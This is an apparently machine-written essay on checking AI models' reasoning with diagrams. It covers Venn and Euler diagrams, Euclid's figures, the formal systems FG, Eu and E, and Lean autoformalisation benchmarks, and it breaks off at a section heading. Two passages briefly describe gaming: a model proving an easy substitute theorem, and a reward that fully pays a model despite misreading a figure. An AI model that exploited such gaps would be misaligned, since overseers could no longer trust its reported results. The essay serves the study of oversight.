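A free ride leaves an overseer no written step to check. If a model draws P, Q and R as circles and then writes "so R and Q have nothing in common", the whole inference happened in the drawing. The overseer has to check that the model drew the premises correctly and that the arrangement had to come out that way for a logical reason. In this example it did, because a circle inside P can't overlap a circle outside P, just as a set contained in P can't share members with a set that has nothing in common with P.

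### When the drawing adds something false

Space also has constraints that have no counterpart in logic. If someone tells you that a lamp is next to a sofa, you can repeat the sentence without knowing which side the lamp is on, but to draw the room you have to choose a side. *Equivalences in Euler-based diagram systems through normal forms* defines this property, specificity, as a system's inability to express some information without also expressing something that doesn't follow from it. Other writers call it overspecificity. Euler used his three diagrams to avoid this problem. If he had drawn only the one with B outside C, a reader might have concluded that no C is B, which the premises don't support.

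Drawing every case doesn't always help, because sometimes the true case is impossible to draw. Suppose four students each take three of a school's four evening classes, and each skips a different one:

| Student | Art | Baking | Chess | Drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Carla | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Dev | no | yes | yes | yes |

In the table, any three of the four classes (art, baking, chess and drama) have a student in common, so all four premises are true. But nobody takes all four classes.

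In a diagram with one circle per class, under Euler's convention that an overlap has something in it, each premise requires three circles to share a region. Circles are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Helly's theorem states that if every three of four convex regions in a plane share a point, then all four share a point.

To see why the theorem holds here, we choose a point in each triple overlap and name it after the student who belongs there. There are two cases.

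- One point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. Say it is Dev's. Ana's, Ben's and Carla's points are all in the art circle, so the whole triangle is too, and so is Dev's point. Dev's point was already in the other three circles, so it is in all four.
- Otherwise, the points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Say one diagonal joins Ana to Ben and the other joins Carla to Dev. Ana's and Ben's points are both in art and baking, so the line between them is too. Carla's and Dev's points are both in chess and drama, so the line between them is too. The lines cross at a point in all four circles.

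The same reasoning works whichever point is inside and whichever students the diagonals join. So anyone who draws the four premises with circles also draws a region common to all four circles, and a reader who follows Euler's convention will wrongly conclude that somebody takes every class.

Lemon and Pratt devised this kind of example in 1997. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Arkoudas (2005), in *Diagrammatic and Symbolic Reasoning*, both repeat it with only three of the four premises. Those three don't guarantee a point in all four circles, because they also hold when three of the circles overlap in pairs around a gap and all three lie inside the fourth.

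This failure would be hard for an overseer to catch because the model has misread nothing. Every premise matches the drawing, and the four circles do share a common region. The fault lies in the drawing's convention, and Venn-I avoids it by allowing a region to be empty. The region common to all four sets still appears, but shading marks it as empty, and each of the four triple overlaps has an X in the part outside that region. The curves can be ovals but can't all be circles, because four circles can't form all sixteen combinations of four sets.

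Allowing irregular shapes while keeping Euler's convention replaces one limit with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such shapes face limits on which networks can be drawn on a flat page without lines crossing. For example, nobody can join each of five points to all the others without a crossing.

### Moving between sentences and diagrams

Models usually reason in a mixture of words and pictures, so an overseer needs rules for getting information from one to the other. The logicians Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy built such rules into Hyperproof, a program from the 1990s for teaching logic. It shows a chessboard with blocks on it next to a list of sentences. Each block is small, medium or large, and is a cube, a tetrahedron or a dodecahedron. Oberlander, Cox and Stenning (1996), in *Proof styles in multimodal reasoning*, list its main rules for working with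 the board:

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| Apply | Takes information from sentences and adds it to the board |
| Observe | Takes information from the board and writes it as a sentence |
| Assume | Adds an assumption, on the board or as a sentence |
| Close | Declares that a sentence contradicts another sentence or the board |
| Check truth of assumptions | Declares that all the assumptions are true on the current board |
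| Exhaust | Declares that the cases cover every possibility |
| Merge | Finds what the cases have in common and shows it on the board |
| Inspect | Finds what the cases have in common and writes it as a sentence |

Hyperproof also has symbols that avoid overspecificity. A paper bag stands for a block of known size but unknown shape. A cylinder with a question mark stands for a block whose size and shape are both unknown, so it covers nine possibilities.

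Suppose the board has one such cylinder, and the given sentences are "the block is a cube or a tetrahedron", "if it is a cube, it is large", and "if it is a tetrahedron, it is large". You first assume the block is a cube and use Apply to make it large on the board, then do the same for a tetrahedron. Next, you assume it is a dodecahedron and use Close, because this contradicts the first sentence. You use Exhaust to confirm that there are no other possible shapes. You then use Merge to produce a board with a large block of unknown shape, and Inspect to get the sentence "the block is large".

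A model that drew only the cube, reported that it was large and stopped would have the right answer but no proof, because it couldn't use Exhaust. A checker that works this way doesn't need a reference solution either. In an exam that Oberlander and colleagues describe, Hyperproof accepted two students' different proofs of the same four goals. One proof was short and repetitive, with boards that left little open, and the other was longer and more deeply nested, with more of the abstract symbols.

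In *Diagrams and Natural Deduction*, Eberle (1995) gave Hyperproof a formal syntax and semantics, showed that its major rules are valid, and proved completeness for four parts of the system.

Arkoudas later developed a framework that doesn't depend on one kind of diagram. It represents a diagram as a list of objects, with a set of possible values for each object's attributes. For example, if a clock shows a time after 2:30 and before 3:00, its hour is 2 and its minute is between 31 and 59. A logical sentence about the clock can then be true ("the minute is above 30"), false ("the hour is 5") or unknown ("the minute is below 45"). The framework's rules let a reasoner extract sentences from a diagram or use sentences to narrow down the diagram's possible values. Arkoudas proved that these rules are sound.

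This approach could also handle imprecise readings. The heights of the four bars in the tent chart from the first section total 170. If each reading might be off by 1, the total is between 166 and 174, and the average is between 41.5 and 43.5. The average is above 40 in every case, so the conclusion holds even though no single reading is certain. If each reading might be off by 3, the average could be from 39.5 to 45.5, so the correct verdict is "unknown".

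Reasoning with a diagram that leaves possibilities open can be harder to check. Three Hyperproof blocks of unknown size and shape, for example, represent 729 possible combinations. Arkoudas notes that proofs using this kind of reasoning can be considerably more complicated to check than proofs written only in sentences.

A formal checker also needs a formal description of the diagram. Linker, Burton and Jamnik (2017), in *Tactical Diagrammatic Reasoning*, extended Speedith, a program that helps people construct proofs with Euler diagrams. Speedith stores each diagram as a description of its curves and regions, applies the rules to that description, and then draws the picture. A multimodal model often starts from a picture instead, so it can misread the diagram before any rule applies.

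### Can a diagram be a proof?

Castro-Manzano lists several sceptics of reasoning with diagrams. Joseph-Louis Lagrange said in the preface to his book on mechanics that it contained no figures. Jean Dieudonné wanted formal proofs to avoid geometric intuition altogether. Neil Tennant suggested that a diagram is only a heuristic that prompts a person to make certain inferences. The worries behind these views are that spatial features can lead people into fallacies and that a drawing of one case can't prove something about all cases.

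Shin's soundness theorem addresses both worries about her diagrams. It rules out fallacies for anyone who applies the rules correctly, and it covers every situation that the diagrams could describe. Barwise and Etchemendy concluded that there is "no principled distinction" between text-based and diagram-based systems of inference. Hammer (1995) proved soundness and completeness for several other systems, including a version of Euler's circles and a system that mixes diagrams with sentences.

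The sceptics were still right about Euler's original circles, as the evening classes example shows. But a badly chosen rule about sentences would be just as dangerous, so the problem with Euler's circles is a reason to prove that a system is sound before using it, not to reject diagrams.

Miller's translation gives every Venn diagram a sentence that could do the same logical work, so a sceptic might say the diagrams are unnecessary. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Silvia De Toffoli holds that a diagrammatic method counts as proof only if someone could spell out its content as a finite list of propositions. Brendan Larvor thinks that some mathematical inferences, including some made with diagrams, have a logic of their own that ordinary formal logic would seriously distort. Paolo Mancosu doubts that proof is the most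 fruitful thing to ask about, and would rather study how diagrams help mathematicians discover and explain things. De Toffoli's requirement has a practical advantage for an overseer, because a checker can't test a step by rule if nobody can state what the step claims.

The reply to the sceptics works only for diagrams with fixed conventions. De Toffoli also requires that people can clearly identify and reproduce the features of a diagram that carry mathematical meaning. In Venn-I, it matters whether an X is inside a curve, but the curve's size and colour don't. Photographs have no conventions that specify which features matter. If a model concludes from a photograph of a living room that the sofa blocks the door, no soundness theorem covers that step, though ordinary logic still applies to whatever the model then writes.

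A freehand sketch can look exactly like a logic diagram but have no fixed conventions. Suppose a model draws two overlapping ovals labelled "customers" and "subscribers" and writes "so some customers are subscribers". The conclusion follows under Euler's convention, but under Venn's the same drawing carries no information. The overseer can't tell whether the picture supports the conclusion without knowing which convention the model is using.

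## When a geometric figure supports a conclusion

In a Venn diagram, curves stand for sets, which have no shape. A geometric figure resembles its subject more closely. *On the representational role of Euclidean diagrams* (Dal Magro and Valente, 2021) points out that some relations visible in such a figure, like one line crossing another, are the same relations that the proof is about. This makes figures easy to use, but it also tempts people to infer too much from them. For example, two sides of a drawn triangle may look equal even though the argument is supposed to cover triangles in which those sides are unequal.

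The best-studied examples come from Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook from around 300 BC that proves most of its geometry with the help of figures. By the end of the 19th century, mathematicians had come to see this as a lack of rigour and rebuilt geometry on axioms that don't use figures. But *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2009) points out that people in many cultures had read and written proofs like Euclid's for over two thousand years without getting stuck in arguments about which steps were correct. If the proofs had relied on vague intuition, you would expect more disagreement.

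### What Euclid takes from a figure

The philosopher Ken Manders offered an explanation in *The Euclidean Diagram* (dated 1995, published 2008), which divides a figure's properties into two kinds. An exact property, such as two lengths being equal or an angle being a right angle, fails under the slightest redrawing. A co-exact property survives some redrawing. For example, a point inside a triangle usually stays inside if you nudge it or bend the sides a little.

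Manders found that Euclid reads only co-exact facts from figures. Euclid has to assume or prove exact facts in the text. He sometimes concludes from a figure that one angle is larger than another, but only when the figure shows the smaller angle inside the larger one.

The rule makes sense because people can usually agree on whether two lines cross, but not on whether two separate lines differ slightly in length. Manders thought a practice allowing exact readings would collapse into "irresolvably conflicting judgements" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

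Old manuscripts of the *Elements* fit this account. Saito found that they often show a rectangle or even a square where the proposition concerns any parallelogram, and an isosceles or right triangle where it concerns any triangle. These figures would mislead anyone who took lengths or angles from them.

Whether two lines cross on the page is co-exact, but whether they are parallel is exact, because the slightest tilt would make them meet somewhere, perhaps far off the page. No figure can show that two lines never meet, and Avigad and colleagues note that Euclid states in the text that lines are parallel. Błaszczyk and Petiurenko (2022), in *On diagrams accompanying reductio ad absurdum proofs in Euclid’s Elements book I*, question Manders's distinction with a model of geometry that keeps straight lines and equal angles but violates Euclid's parallel postulate, so some lines that the postulate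 requires to meet don't. A checker shouldn't accept a claim about parallels just because the lines look right.

### Seeing one angle inside another

Proposition 16 of Book I, or I.16, shows how the two kinds of fact work together. It states that if you extend one side of a triangle, the exterior angle this creates is greater than either of the two interior angles opposite it. Here is the proof for one of those angles:

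1. Take a triangle ABC and extend BC to D. The goal is to show that angle ACD is greater than angle BAC.
2. Let E be the midpoint of AC. Draw a line from B through E and continue it to F, so that EF equals BE. Join F to C.
3. AE equals EC, BE equals EF, and the angles AEB and CEF are equal because they are opposite each other where two lines cross. The triangles ABE and CFE are therefore congruent, so angle BAC equals angle ACF.
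4. Angle ACF is part of angle ACD, so ACD is greater than ACF.
5. Therefore, ACD is greater than BAC.

For example, if B is at (0, 0), C at (4, 0) and A at (1, 3), then F is at (5, 3). The angles BAC and ACF are both about 63 degrees, and ACD is 135 degrees.

The equalities in step 3 would fail if F moved at all, so they need the justification the text gives them. In step 4, the text doesn't explain why ACF is part of ACD, so the reader has to see it in the figure. This fact is co-exact and would still hold in a fairly inaccurate drawing. Avigad and colleagues add that step 3 also needs the figure, to confirm that the two angles at E are opposite each other.

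### One figure, many triangles

Manders's distinction between exact and co-exact properties helps explain how the single triangle drawn for I.16 can support a conclusion about every triangle. Triangles differ in their exact properties, such as the sizes of their angles, but they all consist of three segments that enclose a region. A co-exact fact about the starting figure can therefore hold for all of them.

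Problems arise when the proof adds something to the figure. Suppose you draw the perpendicular from A to the line BC. In the triangle above, it meets the line at (1, 0), between B and C. If you move A to (5, 3), the angle at C becomes obtuse and the perpendicular meets the line at (5, 0), outside the triangle. That the perpendicular falls inside the triangle is a co-exact fact, but it isn't true of every triangle.

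A proof that doesn't account for this can still have a true conclusion. To find the area of the first triangle, you can add the two right triangles on either side of the perpendicular, which gives 1.5 + 4.5 = 6. In the second triangle, you have to subtract a small right triangle from a large one, which gives 7.5 − 1.5 = 6. Half the base times the height gives the correct area for both, but a proof that only adds doesn't cover the second triangle.

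Avigad and colleagues give an example in which the figure alone doesn't show which conclusions are justified. A line passes through points a and b, and points c and d lie on opposite sides of it. The segment from c to d crosses the line at point e. You may conclude that e lies between c and d, because they are on opposite sides of the line. But it doesn't follow that e lies between a and b, even if it does in your drawing, because other choices of c and d would put e outside the segment from a to b.

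A symmetrical cross looks the same after a 90-degree turn, except for its labels. The permitted conclusion depends on how the cross was constructed, so an overseer who has the picture but not the construction can't check the step. Avigad and colleagues informally tried the exercise of judging which conclusions are permitted on non-mathematical friends and relatives, who didn't find the expected answers intuitively clear.

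### Drawing every case, or certifying one figure

Logicians have built formal systems that solve the generality problem in different ways. Nathaniel Miller's system FG produces every arrangement that could result from each construction step, and a co-exact fact counts as general only if it appears in all of them. For the perpendicular from A, the cases would include the perpendicular falling inside the triangle, along a side and outside the triangle.

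FG represents lines as flexible curves, and only how they divide the page matters. It records exact facts by marking segments or angles as equal, so nobody has to judge them by eye. These markings appear as text in Miller's computer program CDEG, according to its University of Northern Colorado manual.

Because the curves are flexible, FG can also produce arrangements that real straight lines couldn't form. A missing case could allow a false conclusion, but these extra cases only add work, which can become a serious problem. I.16 needs no extra cases if you first extend the triangle's sides to the edge of the frame, but I.2, which copies a length to a new place, needs many because its construction uses circles. Avigad and colleagues report that Miller concedes the cases can be difficult to work through.

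John Mumma's system, Eu, keeps one figure and certifies which of its features are general. The figure is drawn on a grid, and equations and inequalities keep its lines straight and its circles convex. One set of rules governs how to construct the figure, and a second set extracts smaller figures whose co-exact features must hold every time that construction is carried out. For I.16, the second set extracts a figure with angle ACF inside angle ACD, and a further rule turns it into the statement that ACF is smaller than ACD. Eu records exact facts in sentences, separately from the figure.

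This is closer to how a person reads Euclid, but it is hard to get right. Miller (2012), in *On the Inconsistency of Mumma's Eu*, showed that the rules of Eu as first published led to a contradiction, and traced this largely to the way the system limited the number of cases. Eu also couldn't prove several wide classes of correct claims. Mumma (2019), in *The Eu Approach to Formalizing Euclid*, responded with repairs. Even an expert's carefully written rules for skipping cases can go wrong, so a model's unstated judgement that its figure is typical deserves little trust.

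### Replacing the figure with rules

Avigad and colleagues went further in their system, E, which contains no pictures. In E, a diagram is a collection of co-exact statements that the construction guarantees, such as "b is between a and c" or "a is inside the circle". A proof combines four main kinds of step:

| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Adds a point, line or circle | If two lines intersect, let a be the point where they meet. |
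| Diagrammatic | Derives a co-exact fact from others | If b is between a and c, and b is on line L, then a and c are not on the same side of L. |
| Metric | Derives a fact about sizes from others | If x is less than y, then x + z is less than y + z. |
| Transfer | Connects positions with sizes | If b is between a and c, then ab + bc = ac. |

E also has two special rules for Euclid's arguments that place one triangle on top of another.

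You can use these rules to justify the step in I.16 that relied on seeing one angle inside another:

- E lies between A and C, and also between B and F. A, E and F are therefore all on the same side of line BC.
- The line from B to F crosses AC at E, so F is on the opposite side of AC from B. The line from B to D crosses AC at C, so D is also on the opposite side from B. F and D are therefore on the same side of AC.
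- A transfer rule states that when both these conditions hold, angle ACD = angle ACF + angle FCD.
- F isn't on line BC, so angle FCD is greater than zero. Angle ACD is therefore greater than angle ACF.

Nothing here depends on the triangle's shape, so the argument covers every triangle without drawing any of them.

A proof in E can use a co-exact fact without writing out the small steps behind it if a chain of diagrammatic rules leads to the fact without splitting into cases. A computer can find these facts in time polynomial in the number of points, lines and circles. If the argument depends on different possible arrangements, the proof has to treat them separately.

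This makes E stricter than Euclid in places. In Proposition I.35, Euclid claims that two parallelograms have equal areas if they share a base and lie between the same parallel lines. He proves this for one arrangement, but E requires a proof for the others too. In I.2, Euclid assumes that a certain point lies inside a circle, while E requires a proof that its distance from the centre is less than the radius. A fact about position can therefore depend on a comparison of lengths, which a rough figure may show incorrectly.

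### What the rules of E guarantee

The previous section described soundness and completeness for Venn diagrams. Avigad and colleagues proved both for E, but here the rules have to be correct about space as well as logic. A claim in E says that if some points, lines and circles have certain properties, you can construct others with certain further properties. In symbols, this is Γ ⇒ ∃x. Δ, where Γ lists the given properties, x stands for the new objects and Δ lists what is true of the resulting figure. The theorem is:

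The statement Γ ⇒ ∃x. Δ is provable in the formal system E if and only if it is true in every plane F × F, where F is a Euclidean field.

A field is a number system in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). A field is Euclidean if it is ordered and every non-negative number in it has a square root in the field. A point in the plane is a pair of numbers from such a field.

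Allowing square roots in the coordinates guarantees that lines and circles meet where they should. In I.1, Euclid builds an equilateral triangle on a given segment by drawing a circle around each end. If the ends are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the circles cross at (1/2, √3/2). If every coordinate had to be a ratio of whole numbers, the circles would have no point in common, though a drawing would look the same. De Toffoli (2022), in *What are mathematical diagrams?*, notes that Euclid had no axiom that would prove the point exists and, on Manders's account, relied on the figure. E has a rule that lets a proof infer that the circles intersect.

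Avigad and colleagues left area out of their completeness proof, though they expect the same method to cover it. E is also incomplete for the ordinary plane, where coordinates can be any real numbers. A 60-degree angle can be split into three equal parts in that plane, but not with a ruler and compass, so E can't prove that the parts exist. E is still sound there, because the real numbers are a Euclidean field.

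In preliminary tests, Avigad and colleagues gave E's rules to general-purpose reasoning programs. The programs confirmed most of the test inferences instantly, and only a few took more than a few seconds. These tests covered individual steps in a proof that someone had already found. Avigad and colleagues didn't attempt the much harder problem of finding the right construction.

### "All triangles are isosceles"

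A well-known false proof shows what can go wrong when someone reads the right kind of property from a bad figure. Norman discusses it in a doctoral thesis as a case where Euclid's diagrams appear unreliable. The version given by Bogomolny, in *All Triangles Are Isosceles*, goes like this for a triangle ABC:

1. Draw the line that bisects angle C, and the perpendicular bisector of AB. Call the point where they meet P.
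2. P is on the perpendicular bisector of AB, so PA = PB.
3. Draw perpendiculars from P to CA and CB, meeting them at U and V. P is on the bisector of angle C, so PU = PV and CU = CV.
4. The right triangles PUA and PVB have two pairs of equal sides, so their third sides are equal too: UA = VB.
5. Therefore, CA = CU + UA = CV + VB = CB.

The usual figure shows P inside the triangle, with U and V on its sides, so the last step looks valid. But this placement is wrong for the triangle with C at (0, 0), A at (6, 0) and B at (0, 8). The bisector at C is the line y = x, and the perpendicular bisector of AB passes through the midpoint (3, 4) with slope 3/4. They meet at P = (7, 7), which is outside the triangle.

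| | False figure | Actual triangle |
|---|---|---|
| P | Inside the triangle | (7, 7), outside the triangle |
| U | Between C and A | (7, 0), beyond A |
| V | Between C and B | (0, 7), between C and B |
| Length of CA | CU + UA | CU − UA = 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Length of CB | CV + VB | CV + VB = 7 + 1 = 8 |

All the equalities in steps 2 to 4 are true of this triangle: PA = PB = √50, PU = PV = 7, CU = CV = 7, and UA = VB = 1. The mistake is to add CU and UA when U lies beyond A.

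"U is between C and A" is a co-exact claim, so the proof follows Manders's rule about what to read from a figure. But Manders also held that the rule works only if the figure is properly constructed, and this one wasn't. Bogomolny explains that P always lies on the circle through A, B and C, because both lines cut the arc from A to B opposite C in half. If you construct the two lines carefully for a triangle with clearly unequal sides, P visibly falls outside it.

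Sketching more cases may not expose the mistake. UC Riverside's *More Drawings for the Isosceles Triangle Fallacy* points out that P can also be drawn on the triangle or outside it, in figures no rougher than ordinary hand-drawn ones. If a sketch puts both U and V beyond the ends of the sides, both side lengths are found by subtraction, and the argument again gives CA = CB.

The true arrangement follows from the correct steps in the false proof. CU and CV have the same length, d, and UA and VB have the same length, e. Each side is therefore either d + e or d − e. If the sides are unequal, one must be d + e and the other d − e, so d is their average and e is half the difference between them.

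It also means the error can be almost invisible. If CA is 6.9 and CB is 7.1, U lies only 0.1 beyond A, which is about 7 pixels in an image where CA is 500 pixels long. Co-exact properties survive some redrawing, but sometimes only a tiny amount, and here that amount shrinks towards zero as CA and CB get closer in length.

E blocks the false proof because its transfer rule lets you add CU and UA only after you have established that U is between C and A. No valid proof can establish that for every triangle, because it is false for this one.

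### Checking a model's geometric step

If a model uses this figure and writes, "U lies on side CA, so CA = CU + UA," an overseer should first work out what kind of property the model read. U's position on CA is a co-exact property, so a figure could support it. If the model writes that two sides look equal or that an angle looks like a right angle, the overseer should reject the step unless the problem gives the fact or the model has proved it. Sides of 6.9 and 7.1 can look equal even in an accurate drawing. But printed lengths and marks for equal sides give exact facts, so the overseer only has to check that the model read them correctly.

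For a co-exact property, the overseer also needs to know whether the figure was constructed accurately. If the model drew it with code, the overseer can check whether the code calculated P as the meeting point of the two lines or placed it somewhere plausible. Pictures from image generators and sketches from users come with no such record, so the overseer has to compare them with the wording of the problem.

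Some proofs can't have an accurate figure. About a quarter of the proofs in Books I and III of the *Elements* work by contradiction, according to Dal Magro and Valente. One of them, III.10, supposes that two different circles meet at more than two points, then shows that this is impossible. Rejecting its figure as inaccurate would mean rejecting a good proof, so an overseer should instead check that each thing the model reads from the figure follows from the stated assumptions.

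Finally, the overseer has to check whether the problem allows other cases. If it fixes the sides at 6, 8 and 10, one accurate figure is enough to show that U lies beyond A. If it concerns any triangle, the overseer could rerun the model's drawing code with different coordinates. A single failure would disprove the step, but some triangles can't test it. With A at (6, 0) and B at (0, 6), the two bisectors are the same line, so there is no single point P to check. Even a thousand successes wouldn't prove that the step always works. That requires either a complete set of cases, as in FG, or an argument from the construction alone, like the one E gives for the angles in I.16.

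## Turning figures and charts into statements a machine can check

An overseer who checks diagrams by the rules in the last two sections has to keep going back to the picture. In another strategy, a model translates the picture once into formal statements or a table of data, and a program then checks the reasoning without the picture.

For geometry, the program is often Lean, a proof assistant. A person or model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's axioms and earlier results. Many proofs build on Mathlib, a large shared library of such results. Researchers call translation into such a language autoformalisation.

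### What the program guarantees

The program can establish that the conclusion follows from the formal statements, but not that those statements match the picture, because it never receives the picture.

What counts as a match depends on the question. If the question is about one chart, every statement in Γ has to be true of that chart, but Γ can leave out details, such as the colour of the bars, if the calculation doesn't use them.

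A general theorem places stricter requirements on Γ, which has to contain the problem's assumptions and nothing that goes beyond them. If an assumption is missing, the formal theorem may be false, and if an extra one is included, the theorem may be true but cover fewer cases than the problem does. Suppose a problem concerns any triangle ABC, and the drawn triangle happens to have AB = AC. A model that copies this equality into Γ has described the drawing correctly, and Lean will accept a proof that the angles at B and C are equal, even though the proof covers only isosceles triangles.

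### One problem on its way into Lean

*Euclean* (2026) gives a Lean version of a problem from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. HOW, BOW and DAH are equilateral triangles, WO is 7 and AH is 2. Points D, A and B lie on a line in that order, and the goal is to find the length of BA.

A person would probably draw the figure and reason like this:

1. H and B are the far corners of two equilateral triangles on opposite sides of OW, so HB is twice the height of one triangle. That makes it 7√3, and its square is 147.
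2. A is between D and B, and angle DAH is 60 degrees, so angle HAB is 120 degrees.
3. By the cosine rule, 147 = BA² + 4 + 2·BA, so BA² + 2·BA − 143 = 0.
4. The solutions are 11 and −13, and a length can't be negative, so BA = 11.

The Lean theorem states that BA is 11 under a list of assumptions. Some come straight from the wording, such as the two lengths. Others describe the arrangement that a person would see in the figure:

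| Assumption | In Lean | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Order: A is between D and B | `Sbtw ℝ D A B` | BA could also be 13 |
| Side: H and B are on opposite sides of OW | Not written | The other assumptions already imply it |
| Non-degeneracy: no triangle is flat | `AffineIndependent ℝ ![H, O, W]`, and the same for the other two triangles | The side lengths already imply it |

The order matters because D could otherwise lie between A and B. Angle HAB would then be 60 degrees, the equation would become BA² − 2·BA − 143 = 0, and BA would be 13. The theorem would be false, so nobody could prove it. This problem gives the order in words, but many problems show it only in the figure.

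The wording doesn't rule out H and B being the same point. But if they were, D, A and H would lie on one line and DAH couldn't be equilateral, so the Lean version can leave out the side assumption. If the problem had only the first two triangles and asked for the distance from H to B, both could be the same triangle, and the distance would be 0 instead of 7√3. The translator would then have to write that H and B are on opposite sides of OW, which is easy to forget when the figure shows two separate triangles.

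This problem doesn't need the non-degeneracy assumptions, since three points that are all 7 apart can't lie on one line. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem that does need them, from the 2007 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). ABCD is a parallelogram, and a line through A meets DC at F and the line BC at G. A point E lies on a circle with B, C and D, and is equally far from F, G and C. The task is to prove that the line through A cuts angle DAB in half.

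The first Lean version omitted the assumption that A, B and C aren't on one line. That allowed a "parallelogram" with D at (0, 0), A at (0.2, 0), and B and C both at (1, 0). With F and G both at (0.5, 0) and E at (0.75, 1), all the written assumptions hold. But angle DAF is 180 degrees and angle FAB is 0, so AF doesn't bisect angle DAB. People may overlook this case because nobody would draw it. Once experts added the missing assumption, the system proved the theorem.

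### When part of the problem is in the figure

Euclean and MechGeo both work from text alone. *Euclean* justifies this by arguing that a formal problem should state everything in words, but textbook problems often give some information only in a figure.

*MATP-BENCH* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,056 such problems, mostly in plane geometry. The model receives a figure and text, each incomplete without the other. In one task, it must write the formal theorem and prove it. The proof checker alone can't grade this, because a model could state and prove an easy theorem instead. In a second task, the model therefore writes only the theorem, and GPT-4o compares it with one that people wrote.

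He and colleagues tested six models, including o1 and GPT-4.1, giving each ten attempts per problem. These are the average percentages of successes in Lean:

| Level | Theorem only | Theorem and proof |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 40.4 | 6.4 |
| University | 48.5 | 2.9 |
| Competition | 51.3 | 1.3 |

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is still informative. Harder problems were harder to prove but easier to translate. According to He and colleagues, this may be because competition problems tend to give a fuller description in words. Their own formalisers also took about 15 minutes for a competition problem, compared with 25 for a high school problem. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors, 24 percent were missing preconditions or hidden assumptions, and another 23 percent involved information that the model failed to carry over from the problem.

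Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MMFormalizer*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 115 problems in mathematics and physics. Their system also takes pictures as input and produces Lean statements. On one set of problems about functions, Lean could process 80 percent of GPT-5's statements, but a person judged that only 30 percent matched the problem. On plane geometry problems from the same source, the figures were 24 and 12 percent. Each percentage is based on few problems, but the gap on functions is large.

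In *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small multimodal model to turn a figure and its text into statements for a geometry solver rather than for Lean. Their system, SD-GPS, answered 86.4 percent of the test problems in Geometry3K, a benchmark of problems with diagrams. When the solver gets stuck, the model may propose an extra lemma, which the solver verifies before using. This keeps out false lemmas, but the answer can still be wrong if the model misdescribes the figure.

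In 44 percent of the test problems, the figure contains all the points the text mentions and some it doesn't. Before the lemma step, SD-GPS got 94 percent of problems right when the text named every point, 84 percent when the figure had extra ones, and 78 percent when the text and figure matched less neatly. This suggests that the figure is a major source of the remaining errors.

Part of the training rewarded the model for statements that the solver could read, that didn't contradict each other, and that led to the known answer. None of these rewards compares the statements with the figure. Suppose the figure is a triangle with 50 degrees marked at A and 60 degrees at B, and the question asks for the angle at C. If the model swaps the two angles, the statements are still consistent and the solver gets 70 degrees, so the model receives full reward despite misreading the figure. An earlier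 stage of training used reference translations, which should limit the problem. But 86.4 percent is the share of correct answers, and the share of correct translations could be lower.

In *Geoparsing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately a model translates geometry diagrams into formal descriptions. They collected about 29,000 diagrams, some handwritten, with formal descriptions that people had written or corrected. They gave their model only the diagram and an instruction to describe it, then compared the points, lines, circles and relations in its description with those in the reference. It scored 96.4 out of 100 on plane figures and 94.9 on solid ones, higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

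Those scores are good, but small error rates add up over a whole figure. An average plane figure has about 14 items, so at 96.4 percent accuracy per item and with independent errors, the model would get every item right in only about 60 percent of figures. Errors probably cluster in difficult figures, so the real share may well be higher.

Another weakness is that their training reward doesn't directly penalize the model for leaving out a faint line, because it measures what fraction of the items the model listed are in the reference. Their evaluation does count omissions.

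Some errors come from the figure, not the model. *From Symbolic Perception to Logical Deduction* (2026) notes that figures in geometry problems are often rough sketches, and describes a system that checks what it extracts from the figure against the text and filters it accordingly. This should remove some false equalities, like AB = AC in a triangle that only looks isosceles. But a filter that dropped everything the text doesn't mention would also remove facts that only the figure supplies.

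### Why a statement that compiles may still be wrong

Translation is hard even without a figure. *LeanGeo* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided it in its tests by giving models theorems already written in Lean. It builds on system E, which allows reasoning about positions without a picture, and adds a library of 260 theorems. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 27 percent of the benchmark's 122 problems within four attempts, and no model proved any of the 43 from the IMO.

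In one of their examples, two circles with centres O₁ and O₂ meet at K and B, and a line through B meets them again at A and C. The theorem is that triangles KO₁O₂ and KAC are similar. Several differently arranged figures fit this description, so a proof in LeanGeo has to cover them all, including the arrangements that any single figure leaves out.

LeanGeo leaves many of these cases to an SMT solver, an outside program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In the 2025 version, Lean didn't fully rebuild the solver's proofs, so an overseer had to trust the solver as well as Lean's kernel. Euclean and MechGeo use Mathlib's ordinary definitions instead of special geometry axioms.

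Euclean makes a problem's hidden assumptions explicit before it writes any Lean. It has a language model sketch an informal proof. If the problem puts a point P "on BC" and the sketch adds the areas of triangles ABP and ACP to get the area of ABC, then P must lie between B and C. The model can write that condition into the theorem. Euclean then looks up the matching Mathlib definitions and uses Lean's error messages to repair its code.

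Graduate students judged Euclean's output on 180 fairly difficult competition problems. They saw only statements that had compiled, meaning Lean had accepted them as well-formed. The first statement matched the problem in 48.89 percent of cases, and at least one of five did in 73.33 percent. The higher rate is useful only to an overseer who can tell which of the five is right. On the 15 hardest problems, these rates were 20 and 60 percent.

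Sketching a proof first slightly reduced the share of statements that compiled, from 52 to 50 percent. In a separate comparison on 30 problems, however, human judges found that sketching helped on seven and hurt on three. The sample is small, but the result fits the other evidence that compiling is a poor measure of whether a statement is right.

The Euclean team also produced at least one statement that compiles for each of 177,597 problems. They gave 100 of these statements to Aristotle, an automated theorem prover, and set aside those that were false or that a translation error had made trivial. Of the rest, Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unresolved, which implies that more than half of the sample was defective.

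### Looking for counterexamples

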